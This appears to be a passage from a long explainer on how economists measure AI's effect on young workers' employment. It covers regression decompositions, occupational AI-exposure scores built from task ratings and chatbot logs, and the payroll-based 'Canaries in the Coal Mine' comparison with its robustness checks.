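In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (June 2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens make a similar tally for a current decline. The employment-to-population ratio of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by 2.24 percentage points from April 2023 to December 2025. They attribute about 45% of the fall, or roughly one point, to rising demand for AI jobs, and a larger share to a general fall in job openings.

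Abraham and Kearney collected a separate estimate for each cause, from research designed to isolate it. Rodgers and Kassens instead put five factors into one regression, which relates people's employment, unemployment and labor force participation to conditions in their state and month. The factors are job openings, openings that ask for AI skills, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. Rodgers and Kassens calculate each factor's contribution by multiplying the change in that factor by its estimated relationship with the outcome. A confounder could distort any of these relationships.

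The St. Louis Fed published the contributions for recent college graduates, though not their sums, which are easy to work out.

| Recent graduates, change in points | Employment-to-population ratio | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 | −0.82 |
| AI-related job openings | −0.79 | +1.68 | +0.70 |
| Manufacturing contraction | +2.22 | −1.60 | +0.97 |
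| Foreign-born population | +0.14 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Sum of the five | −1.06 | +2.18 | +0.93 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 | −1.58 |

Unemployment rose by about as much as the factors predict. But they predict only a third of the fall in employment, and they predict a rise in participation, which fell. Almost all of the unpredicted fall in employment therefore consists of graduates who left the labour force or never entered it. The regression does not explain why they did so, though some may have gone on to further study.

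Manufacturing's estimated contribution implies that the loss of factory jobs raised graduates' employment by 2.22 points, which is hard to believe as a causal effect. More likely, the states that lost factory jobs differed in some other way that helped graduates, and the estimate includes the effect of that difference. The AI estimate could likewise include the effect of something else that happened in the states with more AI postings.

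AI's share of graduates' lost employment also depends on which total it is measured against. Its 0.79 points are 24% of the actual fall and 75% of the predicted fall. Job openings and AI postings together account for 196% of the actual rise in unemployment, and manufacturing offsets most of the excess. The contributions also add up to more than the actual rise in the wider group of 18- to 24-year-olds. Fast Company Middle East's *Gen Z's meager job prospects may not have AI to blame* (2026) reports that fewer openings added 2.9 points to their unemployment rate and AI postings added 1.1, for a total of 4.0 points against an actual rise of 3.51.

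### What the AI variable measures

Rodgers and Kassens counted a job advertisement as AI-related if it asked for a skill from one of ten groups, such as machine learning or generative AI. The St. Louis Fed states that this measure doesn't capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs or screen applicants. The Center for American Progress' *Teen Employment Remains Weak* nevertheless cites the study as suggesting that employers are replacing young workers with AI or using it to screen them out, and gives the 45% as the size of that effect.

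The St. Louis Fed interprets more AI postings as a sign of higher skill requirements, which keep beginners out. That's possible, but a posting for a machine-learning engineer is also a job opening, and it isn't obvious why more such postings would leave a 19-year-old cashier without work. The pattern across groups is also odd. The estimated loss is about one point for all 18- to 24-year-olds, but only 0.79 for recent graduates and 0.26 for new entrants with no more than a high school diploma. Much of the loss must therefore come from other young people, presumably students and those with some college, who don't seem the most likely to lose jobs to applicants with AI skills.

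AI's true share could also be larger than 45%, because the biggest factor, job openings, isn't separate from the other causes. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes firms that keep their staff but post few new jobs, and attributes this to the business cycle. But if a firm stops advertising for junior analysts because its senior analysts now use AI, the regression counts the loss under job openings. Interest rates would also act through openings. A regression that controls for openings captures only the part of AI's effect that doesn't go through them.

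### Counting the same job twice

Adding up the causes can overstate their total effect even when every estimate is sound, because causes can act jointly. Suppose imports close a factory and 20 of its workers go on disability benefits, 15 of whom would have found other work if the benefits had not been available. A good study of imports would find 20 lost jobs and a good study of benefits would find 15, for a total of 35, although only 20 people stopped working. Abraham and Kearney warn that their factors overlap in this way, and Charles, Hurst and Schwartz (2019) report some evidence that the decline of manufacturing pushed people onto disability benefits. Part of the 0.17 points for disability may therefore already be counted in the 0.92 for imports.

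Estimating each cause's effect by removing it alone can also miss job losses. Suppose imports closed a factory where robots would otherwise have replaced the workers. Removing either imports or robots alone would save none of the jobs, so this method would attribute the losses to neither.

Offsetting causes can push shares past 100% and hide a large loss for years. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016) found that a housing boom made up for almost all the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. The loss became visible when the boom ended.

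### Blaming the residual on the newest suspect

The part of a decline that known causes don't explain is not evidence for the most discussed cause. Abraham and Kearney's five causes leave 2.1 of the 3.8 points unexplained. In 2018, someone worried about automation might have attributed that remainder to robots and concluded that they had reduced employment far more than the estimates suggested.

One can check such a claim by running the calculation backwards. If robots accounted for the 2.1 points as well as their own 0.43, each one would have had to eliminate about 32 jobs instead of 5.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered 6.2 jobs per robot large but plausible, partly because it agreed with case studies of what robots can do. Those studies don't support 32, and the decomposition by age shows where most of the 2.1 points came from.

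A residual also contains the errors in every estimate used to calculate it. Using the cautious robot estimate lowers the sum of the five causes by 0.20 points, and extending the import estimate to 2018 raises it by 0.28. Depending on these two choices alone, the residual ranges from 1.8 to 2.3 points, a spread larger than the estimated effect of robots.

The graduates' table could lead to the same mistake. It leaves 2.17 points of lost employment unexplained, and since the AI variable excludes automation, someone could attribute that loss to AI taking over jobs. But the regression also has no measure of interest rates, remote work or graduate-school enrolment, and each could explain the loss just as plausibly. Researchers can also name AI as a cause before measuring its effect. In an entry in the St. Louis Fed's *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* (2025), Rodgers and Kassens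 listed AI investment among the likely reasons for young people's difficulties, alongside weak consumer spending and cuts in federal spending, six months before they measured anything about AI. The June regression left out consumer spending, so it could not attribute any of the decline to it.

Including AI in the tally requires the same figures used for robots, an estimate of the jobs lost per unit and a count of the units added. Robots are fairly easy to count because they are installed machines, but AI has no such obvious unit. An analyst could count job advertisements that mention machine learning, workers who use a chatbot once a week, or firms that have handed their customer service to software, and AI's estimated contribution depends on that choice.

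## Choosing a measure of exposure to AI

Most studies of AI and jobs give each occupation an exposure score, which describes how much of its work AI could do or how much of it people already use AI for. Exposure differs from adoption, which is actual use by a worker or firm, so a high score for paralegals does not show that any particular law office uses AI.

Almost all the scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It breaks some 900 occupations into about 19,000 tasks and lists the abilities each occupation requires. Researchers have rated the tasks or the abilities, counted what people ask chatbots to do, or combined these approaches.

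### Rating tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model could do so alone, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 otherwise. Their main score, beta, counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. An occupation's beta is the average of its tasks' scores, with double weight on tasks that O\*NET classes as core.

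Here is beta for an invented clinic assistant. The ratings are also invented, except the one for drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting patients | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Taking blood pressure | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Writing to patients | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Entering visits in the records system | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Authorising drug refills | 1 | E1 | 1 |

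Beta is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 9, or 0.44. Counting only E1 tasks would give 0.33, and counting E2 tasks in full would give 0.56.

The half weight for E2 tasks is a judgement about how much credit to give software that may not exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, showed how much this choice affects the results by counting the Americans who work in occupations with a score above 0.5. With the same task ratings, the count is 5.5 million if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half, and 74.1 million if they get full credit.

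The ratings are also rough. Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from both people and GPT-4, and the two sets of beta scores had a correlation of only 0.59. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the jobs, and GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of its instructions.

Averaging also hides differences between jobs. A beta of 0.5 could mean that half the tasks are E1 and half E0, or that every task is E2. If a job's tasks all depend on one another, employment may not respond until AI can help with all of them, so two jobs with the same beta could fare quite differently.

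### Rating abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe an index that they had first published in 2021. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. Online survey respondents judged how closely each application relates to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over abilities:

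occupation's score = Σ (ability's exposure × prevalence × importance) ÷ Σ (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance are O\*NET's measures of how much an occupation uses an ability and how much the ability matters there. Suppose the clinic assistant needs only two abilities. Oral expression has an exposure of 6 and a weight (prevalence times importance) of 12, and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 1 and a weight of 8. The score is (6 × 12 + 1 × 8) ÷ 20, or 4. Unlike beta, which is a share, this score is meaningful only in comparison with other occupations' scores.

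In 2023 Felten and colleagues made a second version of their index that counts only language modelling, one of the original ten applications. The top occupation changed from genetic counsellors to telemarketers, but the two versions have a correlation of 0.979. Since dropping nine of the ten applications hardly changed the scores, the index probably depends mostly on whether a job needs mental or physical abilities. It also doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces her. Felten and colleagues point out that language models could prompt telemarketers during calls or make the calls themselves.

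### Counting what people use AI for

Logs of chatbot use show what people do with AI rather than what it might do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), a paper for the Anthropic Economic Index, matched over four million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the conversations. In 57% of use, Claude helped someone with a task, such as improving a draft (augmentation), and in 43% it did the task with little human involvement (automation).

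In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) matched about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, held from January to September 2024, to 332 broad work activities that many occupations share. An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution is its importance in the occupation, times the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, times the share in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If writing to patients has an importance of 0.2 in the clinic assistant's job and the two shares are 0.8 and 0.5, it adds 0.08.

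Occupations share activities, so a student who asks Copilot for help with a letter may raise the score of every job that involves letters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) notes that neither company's data show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

### Combining ratings and use

Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure", which Anthropic published in March 2026, combines beta with Claude's logs. A task counts only if its beta is at least 0.5 and it appears at least 100 times in the work-related logs. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores over each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time it takes.

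| Clinic assistant's task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting patients | 25% | none | 0 |
| Taking blood pressure | 25% | none | 0 |
| Writing to patients | 20% | augmentative | 0.10 |
| Entering visits | 20% | automated | 0.20 |
| Authorising drug refills | 10% | below 100 | 0 |

Observed exposure totals 0.30, compared with a beta of 0.44. It excludes drug refills, and Anthropic had not seen Claude do that task. The task of entering visits counts in full toward observed exposure but only half toward beta, because observed exposure uses beta only to decide which tasks qualify.

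Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and 30% of workers have none. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, beta is 94% and observed exposure is 33%.

### Where the scores disagree

The scores mostly agree on which kinds of work are exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's index and a score for exposure to language models. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 indices across 207 occupations and found that one common dimension, roughly how much mental work a job involves, explained 62% of the variation. A second dimension, which explained 15%, separated indices of AI's potential to assist workers from indices of its potential to replace them. Agreement on the first dimension therefore does little to show whether AI will replace workers.

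Some indices differ even in how they rank occupations. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Its scores correlate negatively with Felten's.

An occupation's exposure score can vary widely between measures. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate every task again, using recent news and research and a description of 2026 AI systems, and then weighted the models' answers to fit Claude's logs. Court reporters' score fell from 0.96 under beta to 0.21, and paralegals' score rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, score 0.06 on Copilot's measure, the same as agricultural workers.

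The scores also differ in how exposure relates to wages. Exposure rises with wages on Felten's index and on beta, but the correlation is only 0.13 on the Copilot measure.

### Whether exposure predicts adoption

Workers in more exposed occupations use AI more. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024, exposure strongly predicted who used generative AI. Use rose more steeply with exposure among graduates, people whose work involves abstract reasoning, and people with a say in workplace decisions. Women used AI less than men, mainly in the most exposed occupations. Adoption ranged from under 3% of workers in some countries to about a quarter in others, so an occupation can have the same exposure score across Europe but very different levels of use.

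A comparison group of workers with low exposure to AI still contains some AI users, and more of them each year. Henseke cites a 2024 American survey in which one in eight workers in personal services used AI, compared with nearly half in computer and mathematical jobs.

Scores do worse at predicting which tasks people use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks, one with Claude use and one without, and found that beta was higher for the task with use about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. But observed exposure is zero for any task with a beta of zero, which guarantees part of that result. Among tasks that are feasible according to beta, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

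Usage logs don't match workers' own reports well either. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared scores based on Claude and Copilot usage with an American survey of AI use at work and found no rank correlation above 0.41. Some of the gap probably comes from how conversations are matched to tasks. They cite work by Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task of editing documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it.

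### Exposed workers differ in other ways

Exposed jobs tend to be well-paid office jobs, so anything else that affects office workers can look like an effect of AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the top quarter of observed exposure earned 47% more than workers with none, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of unexposed workers. Exposed workers could also work from home more easily. In the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who were more likely to have in-person jobs, so the unemployment gap between the two groups changed sharply in 2020 for a reason unrelated to AI.

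A simple check is to tabulate pay, education, age and remote work for the high- and low-exposure groups before 2022. If the groups differ a lot, comparing occupations within the same broad family may help. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* related exposure to a score for poor working conditions. Restricting the comparison to occupations in the same family reduced the coefficient on Felten's index by a third, from −0.79 to −0.53, so exposed jobs still differed from others in their family.

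### Usage logs describe one company's customers

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of traffic from businesses that connect their own software to it, according to Yin and Ogut. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of consumer conversations.

Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression with ten exposure scores built from different logs. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. It was negative with scores from consumer conversations and positive with scores from business traffic, though the positive estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

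These results apply less clearly to the published observed exposure measure. Yin and Ogut describe it as beta weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, but Anthropic's method counts only whether a task passes the threshold and how far its use is automated. Once a programming task has passed 100 uses, further conversations add nothing to its score. The mix of customers still affects the measure, because tasks in occupations that rarely use Claude may never reach the threshold.

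Yin and Ogut correct each occupation's score by dividing it by the occupation's over-representation among users. This cut the estimated employment effect by 93% for the Anthropic-based score and by 42% for Copilot's. However, the correction also favours large occupations. It ranks customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers highest, and it would turn a score made only of conversation shares into a list of occupations by size. Repeating the analysis with another company's logs is a cleaner test.

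### Scores made after the outcome began to change

Suppose firms cut junior programming jobs in 2023 because credit was expensive, and the remaining programmers used Claude to cover the work. An exposure score based on 2025 usage logs would then be high for programming partly because employment had fallen, and anyone who regressed employment on that score would attribute the fall to AI.

News coverage could have a similar effect on ratings. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models articles about AI published between January 2025 and June 2026, and reports that AI was replacing paralegals could have raised paralegals' scores. They recognise that such coverage may be promotional, and also calculated scores without the articles.

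One way to detect the problem is to repeat the analysis with a score that predates the change. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) chose Felten's 2021 index for this reason when studying wages after ChatGPT. Another way is to compare successive releases of the same score. Between the first and fifth releases of the Anthropic index, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking, and Yin and Ogut's estimated employment loss rose from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. They attribute this to changes in Claude's users, but feedback from employment to use may also contribute.

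Old exposure scores describe old technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the three rating-based scores it uses are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. Cohere (2026), an AI company, traced how these limits affect policy analyses that still reuse the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Similar circularity can make a score look better validated than it is. Anthropic found that for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, official projections of an occupation's job growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower, and took this as some validation of the measure. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used Felten's index and later beta to identify the occupations AI is most likely to affect in its projections, and observed exposure contains beta. This overlap probably doesn't fully explain the correlation, because beta alone did not predict the projections.

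### Random error usually shrinks the estimate

If a score equals true exposure plus random error, the estimated effect is on average smaller than the true one:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true exposure ÷ (variance of true exposure + variance of error)

Random error in a measure of exposure shrinks the estimated effect of AI because it puts some exposed occupations among the unexposed and vice versa, which makes the two groups more alike. If true exposure has a variance of 0.04 and the error has a variance of 0.01, the estimate is 80% of the true effect, so a loss of four jobs would appear as 3.2.

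Comparing two independent scores of the same thing shows roughly how large the error is. If their errors are unrelated and similar in size, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the scores. The correlation of 0.59 between human and GPT-4 ratings would mean losing about 40% of the effect in a study of individual tasks. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of the error, so the loss should be smaller in a study of occupations. But Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions to agree better with people, so the two sets of ratings probably share some errors that the correlation does not measure.

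Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that measurement error is guaranteed to shrink the estimated effect only if it is unrelated both to true exposure and to whatever else affects employment. If Claude's logs overstate exposure in software, where firms had also over-hired, the error would enlarge the estimate. The estimated effect per point also depends on the score's scale, and doubles if the score differs between two jobs by only half as much as their true exposure does. Reporting effects per standard deviation avoids this scale problem.

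Meng and Chen also warn against treating observed exposure scores as a measure of hours of use. American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working time using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, far less than the scores might suggest.

### The record of earlier scores

An earlier score measured how easily employers could move jobs abroad. Anthropic notes that a prominent version classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, yet most of those jobs had healthy employment growth over the following decade. Offshoring may still have eliminated some jobs, since growth might otherwise have been faster, but the ability to move a job abroad was a poor predictor of whether it would disappear.

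Automating a task can increase employment. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. An exposure score covers only what the machine can do. The effect on employment also depends on costs, demand and how firms reorganise the work.

### Which measure to use

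| Question | Measure to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did jobs that AI could affect diverge after ChatGPT? | Felten's 2021 index, with beta as a second score | Both track pay, and both assume old AI |
| Does automating work affect jobs differently from assisting it? | Observed exposure, with automated and augmentative use kept apart | Claude's customers are not typical workers |
| What do people use AI for now? | Logs from more than one company | No information on people who don't use AI |
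| How many workers in an occupation use AI? | A survey of workers | Small samples for single occupations |
| Which jobs might AI change? | Several scores, or the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories | Exposure has been a poor forecast of job losses |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories, published in August 2026, combine five scores. Four are Felten's index, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, observed exposure and the Copilot score. The fifth comes from Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-3.5 rate tasks in much the same way as Eloundou and colleagues. The Bureau ranks occupations on each score, then takes the middle of the three ranks from rating-based scores and the midpoint of the two from usage-based scores. It sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high. The categories are useful for choosing a career but less useful for estimating effects, because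 they mix old ratings with recent use and hide differences between the scores.

Researchers should choose a main score before looking at the employment data, because with a dozen available it is easy to find one that gives the expected answer. They should then repeat the analysis with a different kind of score. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022) used three side by side, each with different assumptions about what AI can do. Replacing beta with a similar rating by another language model is a weaker test, because both may contain the same mistakes.

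How a result changes across measures can help identify the fault. An effect that appears with beta but vanishes with Copilot's score, which barely tracks wages, may have been caused by something else that hit well-paid workers. An effect that appears only with the latest Claude logs could reflect changes in Claude's customers or an effect of job losses on AI use. It could also be real if AI systems have only recently become able to do that work, in which case it should be strongest in occupations where workers themselves report using AI more.

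## Comparing workers in more and less exposed jobs

Once researchers have chosen an exposure score, they can compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after AI arrived. In spring 2020, it was clear without a comparison group that the pandemic had raised unemployment. But in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory think AI's effects might look more like those of the internet or trade with China, which the business cycle can hide in aggregate figures.

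*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It uses payroll records up to June 2026, when employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no similar gap.

### The payroll sample

The records come from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million American workers. The main sample is a balanced panel, meaning it contains only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. A smaller panel of firms present since January 2018 covers more of the years before ChatGPT.

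Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by beta score into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed. Each quintile contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. In November 2022, the least exposed quintile held 6.4% of workers and the most exposed held 38.3%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month.

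The largest occupations in the bottom quintile include warehouse labourers, housekeepers and forklift drivers. Registered nurses and lorry drivers are in the middle, and customer service representatives, accountants and software developers are at the top. Among men, the largest occupation in the top quintile is chief executive, which suggests that ADP matches job titles to occupations only roughly.

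The economists also sorted workers into six age groups. They divided employment in each combination of age group and quintile by its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### How 11% and 10% become 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The counterfactual is that exposed employment would also have grown by 10%. Actual employment was therefore 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 81%, of the counterfactual level, a shortfall of 19%. Subtracting the growth rates instead gives a gap of 21 percentage points, which is larger because it is measured against employment in 2022 rather than against the counterfactual.

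In November 2022, about 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed quintiles. The same calculation in numbers of people uses this share.

| Per 100 young workers in November 2022 | Start | June 2026 | If all had grown by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Total | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 |

The table shows 12 missing jobs, but some of the people who would have held them may be counted in the row below. A graduate who can't find a junior accounting post and becomes a care worker lowers exposed employment and raises unexposed employment, so the comparison counts her twice. Such spillovers would make the gap larger than the number of jobs lost.

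### The comparison as a regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gap with a regression, which gives a margin of error and allows for controls. For each age group, it relates the percentage change in an occupation's employment to its quintile:

change in employment = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + error

Q₅ equals 1 for occupations in the most exposed quintile and 0 for all others, and Q₂ to Q₄ are defined the same way for their quintiles. The least exposed quintile has no term, so a is its average change, and b₅ is the average change in the most exposed quintile minus a, which is a difference-in-differences estimate. Larger occupations get more weight.

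These are the estimates for the two most exposed quintiles, using the panel of firms present since 2018.

| Age | Fourth quintile, relative to least exposed | Most exposed quintile, relative to least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 points | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

The 17.9-point estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25 points. The estimates for older workers have standard errors of about 3 points, so they can't rule out a loss of several points among workers over 50.

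Among young workers, employment losses in the second and third quintiles of exposure are within 4 points of the first, then rise sharply in the fourth. AI might affect employment only once it can do enough of a job. But the top two quintiles also contain most of the office work, so anything that reduced office hiring would produce the same pattern.

### Event studies

A regression on two dates can't show when the gap opened. An event study repeats the comparison for every month, using the same baseline each time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their regression with each month since 2018 in place of June 2026 and plotted b₅ over time. The value for November 2022 is zero because that month is the baseline.

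If exposed and unexposed occupations were moving in parallel before ChatGPT, the earlier estimates should also be near zero. An effect of AI should then move the estimates away from zero after November 2022, probably gradually, because adoption was gradual. For workers aged 22 to 25, the later estimates fall steadily, to about −18 points by mid-2026. But the earlier estimates are not flat, mainly because exposed occupations did relatively well during the pandemic. The long, smooth decline after 2022 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each month's estimate includes all the changes since the baseline, which makes neighbouring estimates nearly the same measurement.

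Another version compares young workers within the same firm:

log of expected employment = firm-and-quintile effect + firm-and-month effect + γ

The firm-and-quintile effect captures the usual size of each quintile's workforce at each firm. The firm-and-month effect captures anything that changes a firm's young workforce by the same proportion in every quintile, such as a general hiring freeze. The remaining term, γ, varies by quintile and month and measures how far employment in the more exposed quintiles has diverged from employment in the least exposed quintile at the same firm.

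By June 2026 the within-firm estimate, γ, was about −7% for the most exposed quintile and −11% for the fourth, both much smaller than the 18-point gap between occupations. Part of that gap may therefore reflect which firms employ exposed workers, although the within-firm sample is also different. But if AI leads a firm to hire fewer juniors of every kind, the firm-and-month effect absorbs that loss too, so these estimates could be too small. They are also the least stable in the study. Restricting the sample to firms with more young workers moves the estimate for the most exposed quintile from −7% to −5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fourth quintile's from −11% to −13%.

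### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where she had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from one. They added up hires and separations separately over twelve months and divided each total by the group's size a year earlier.

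Separation rates fell for young workers in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs. After 2022, a gap in hiring rates opened between exposed and unexposed jobs. So the young people affected were mostly failing to get jobs rather than losing them.

Hiring matters so much here partly because people spend only four years in the age band. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 was 26 or 27 by June 2026, and roughly nine in ten of the original group had aged out. The study therefore compares two nearly separate sets of people. The number entering exposed jobs could change because students chose different subjects or went on to graduate school at different rates, even if employers wanted the same things as before.

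The starting pay of young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Pay might help show whether employers were offering fewer jobs or fewer young workers were seeking them, but this result is weak evidence because employers are often slow to cut pay and ADP's measure leaves out bonuses and shares.

A general slowdown in hiring could also widen the gap without AI, because it affects people who are about to start a job, and people tend to enter exposed jobs later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the same divergence appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the figures for the younger group are more volatile.

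### Older workers as a placebo

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as a placebo test, repeating the same analysis where no effect should exist. If falling demand for software or call centres explained the gap, employment of 45-year-old developers and customer service staff should have dropped too. But older workers' employment in exposed occupations roughly kept pace with that in unexposed ones.

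Comparing beginners with experienced workers in the same occupation can give good evidence against causes that affect everyone in the occupation equally. It does little to rule out causes that fall mainly on beginners, such as remote work or a hiring freeze at firms that had over-hired.

Experienced workers are not a clean placebo group either. One explanation the economists favour is that AI replaces textbook knowledge while making practical experience more valuable. If so, AI may have raised older workers' employment, and an estimate near zero could reflect that gain offset by a loss from another cause.

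### Automating and complementary use

Beta does not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude conversations from the Anthropic Economic Index. They put each occupation's total AI use, the share of that use that automated tasks, and the share that complemented the worker into one regression.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell 9.8 points more in jobs where the automation share was one standard deviation higher. The difference was 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and 0.6 points for those over 50. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive relationship with employment among workers aged 41 to 49. With later releases of the index, the difference for the youngest group was 8.4 points.

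Interest rates and remote work explain this less easily than they explain the basic gap. But the logs date from 2025 and 2026, after young workers' employment in these occupations had begun to fall, so the job losses may have raised the automation share.

The decline was also larger in states where people used Claude more. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile of jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use relative to their labour force, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. The high-use states probably also have more technology and finance firms, so comparing states may partly repeat the comparison between occupations.

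### What a panel of surviving firms can distort

Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms present in the data throughout the period, so that clients joining or leaving ADP would not be mistaken for changes in employment. But this excludes every firm founded or closed in that time. Firms that survive tend to grow faster, and employment in the panel rose by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% in the official payroll figures. Very few of the firms have under ten employees, and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the national workforce.

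Faster growth would not distort the gap if it applied equally to exposed and unexposed jobs. A bigger problem would be young people finding exposed work at firms outside the panel. If a large insurer hires ten fewer junior analysts and ten new firms each hire one, the panel shows ten lost jobs although the economy has lost none.

The results look similar when firms can enter and leave the sample. But that check covers only ADP's clients, and employment in the unrestricted sample fell by 3.7% while national employment grew, so clients joining and leaving ADP probably affect that sample heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams, and so would not absorb many junior workers, but they leave the question open.

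The size of the decline also depends on how the economists handled missing job titles, which affect about 30% of the records. Where they could, they filled the gaps with the worker's own earlier or later occupation code. Young employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% with this method and by 8% without it. Later codes can add workers to the 2022 count but not to the final month's, which may explain part of the difference.

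### What national surveys show

The Census Bureau's large annual American Community Survey covers workers at every kind of employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with ADP payroll data for 2022 to 2024. In the survey, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was 2.2 points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the ADP data, it was 13.2 points lower. The survey's confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, which excludes the ADP estimate, so sampling error alone does not explain the difference.

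Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in ADP, hardly changes its figure. These are the gaps by sector on that basis.

| Sector | Gap in ADP | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
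| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

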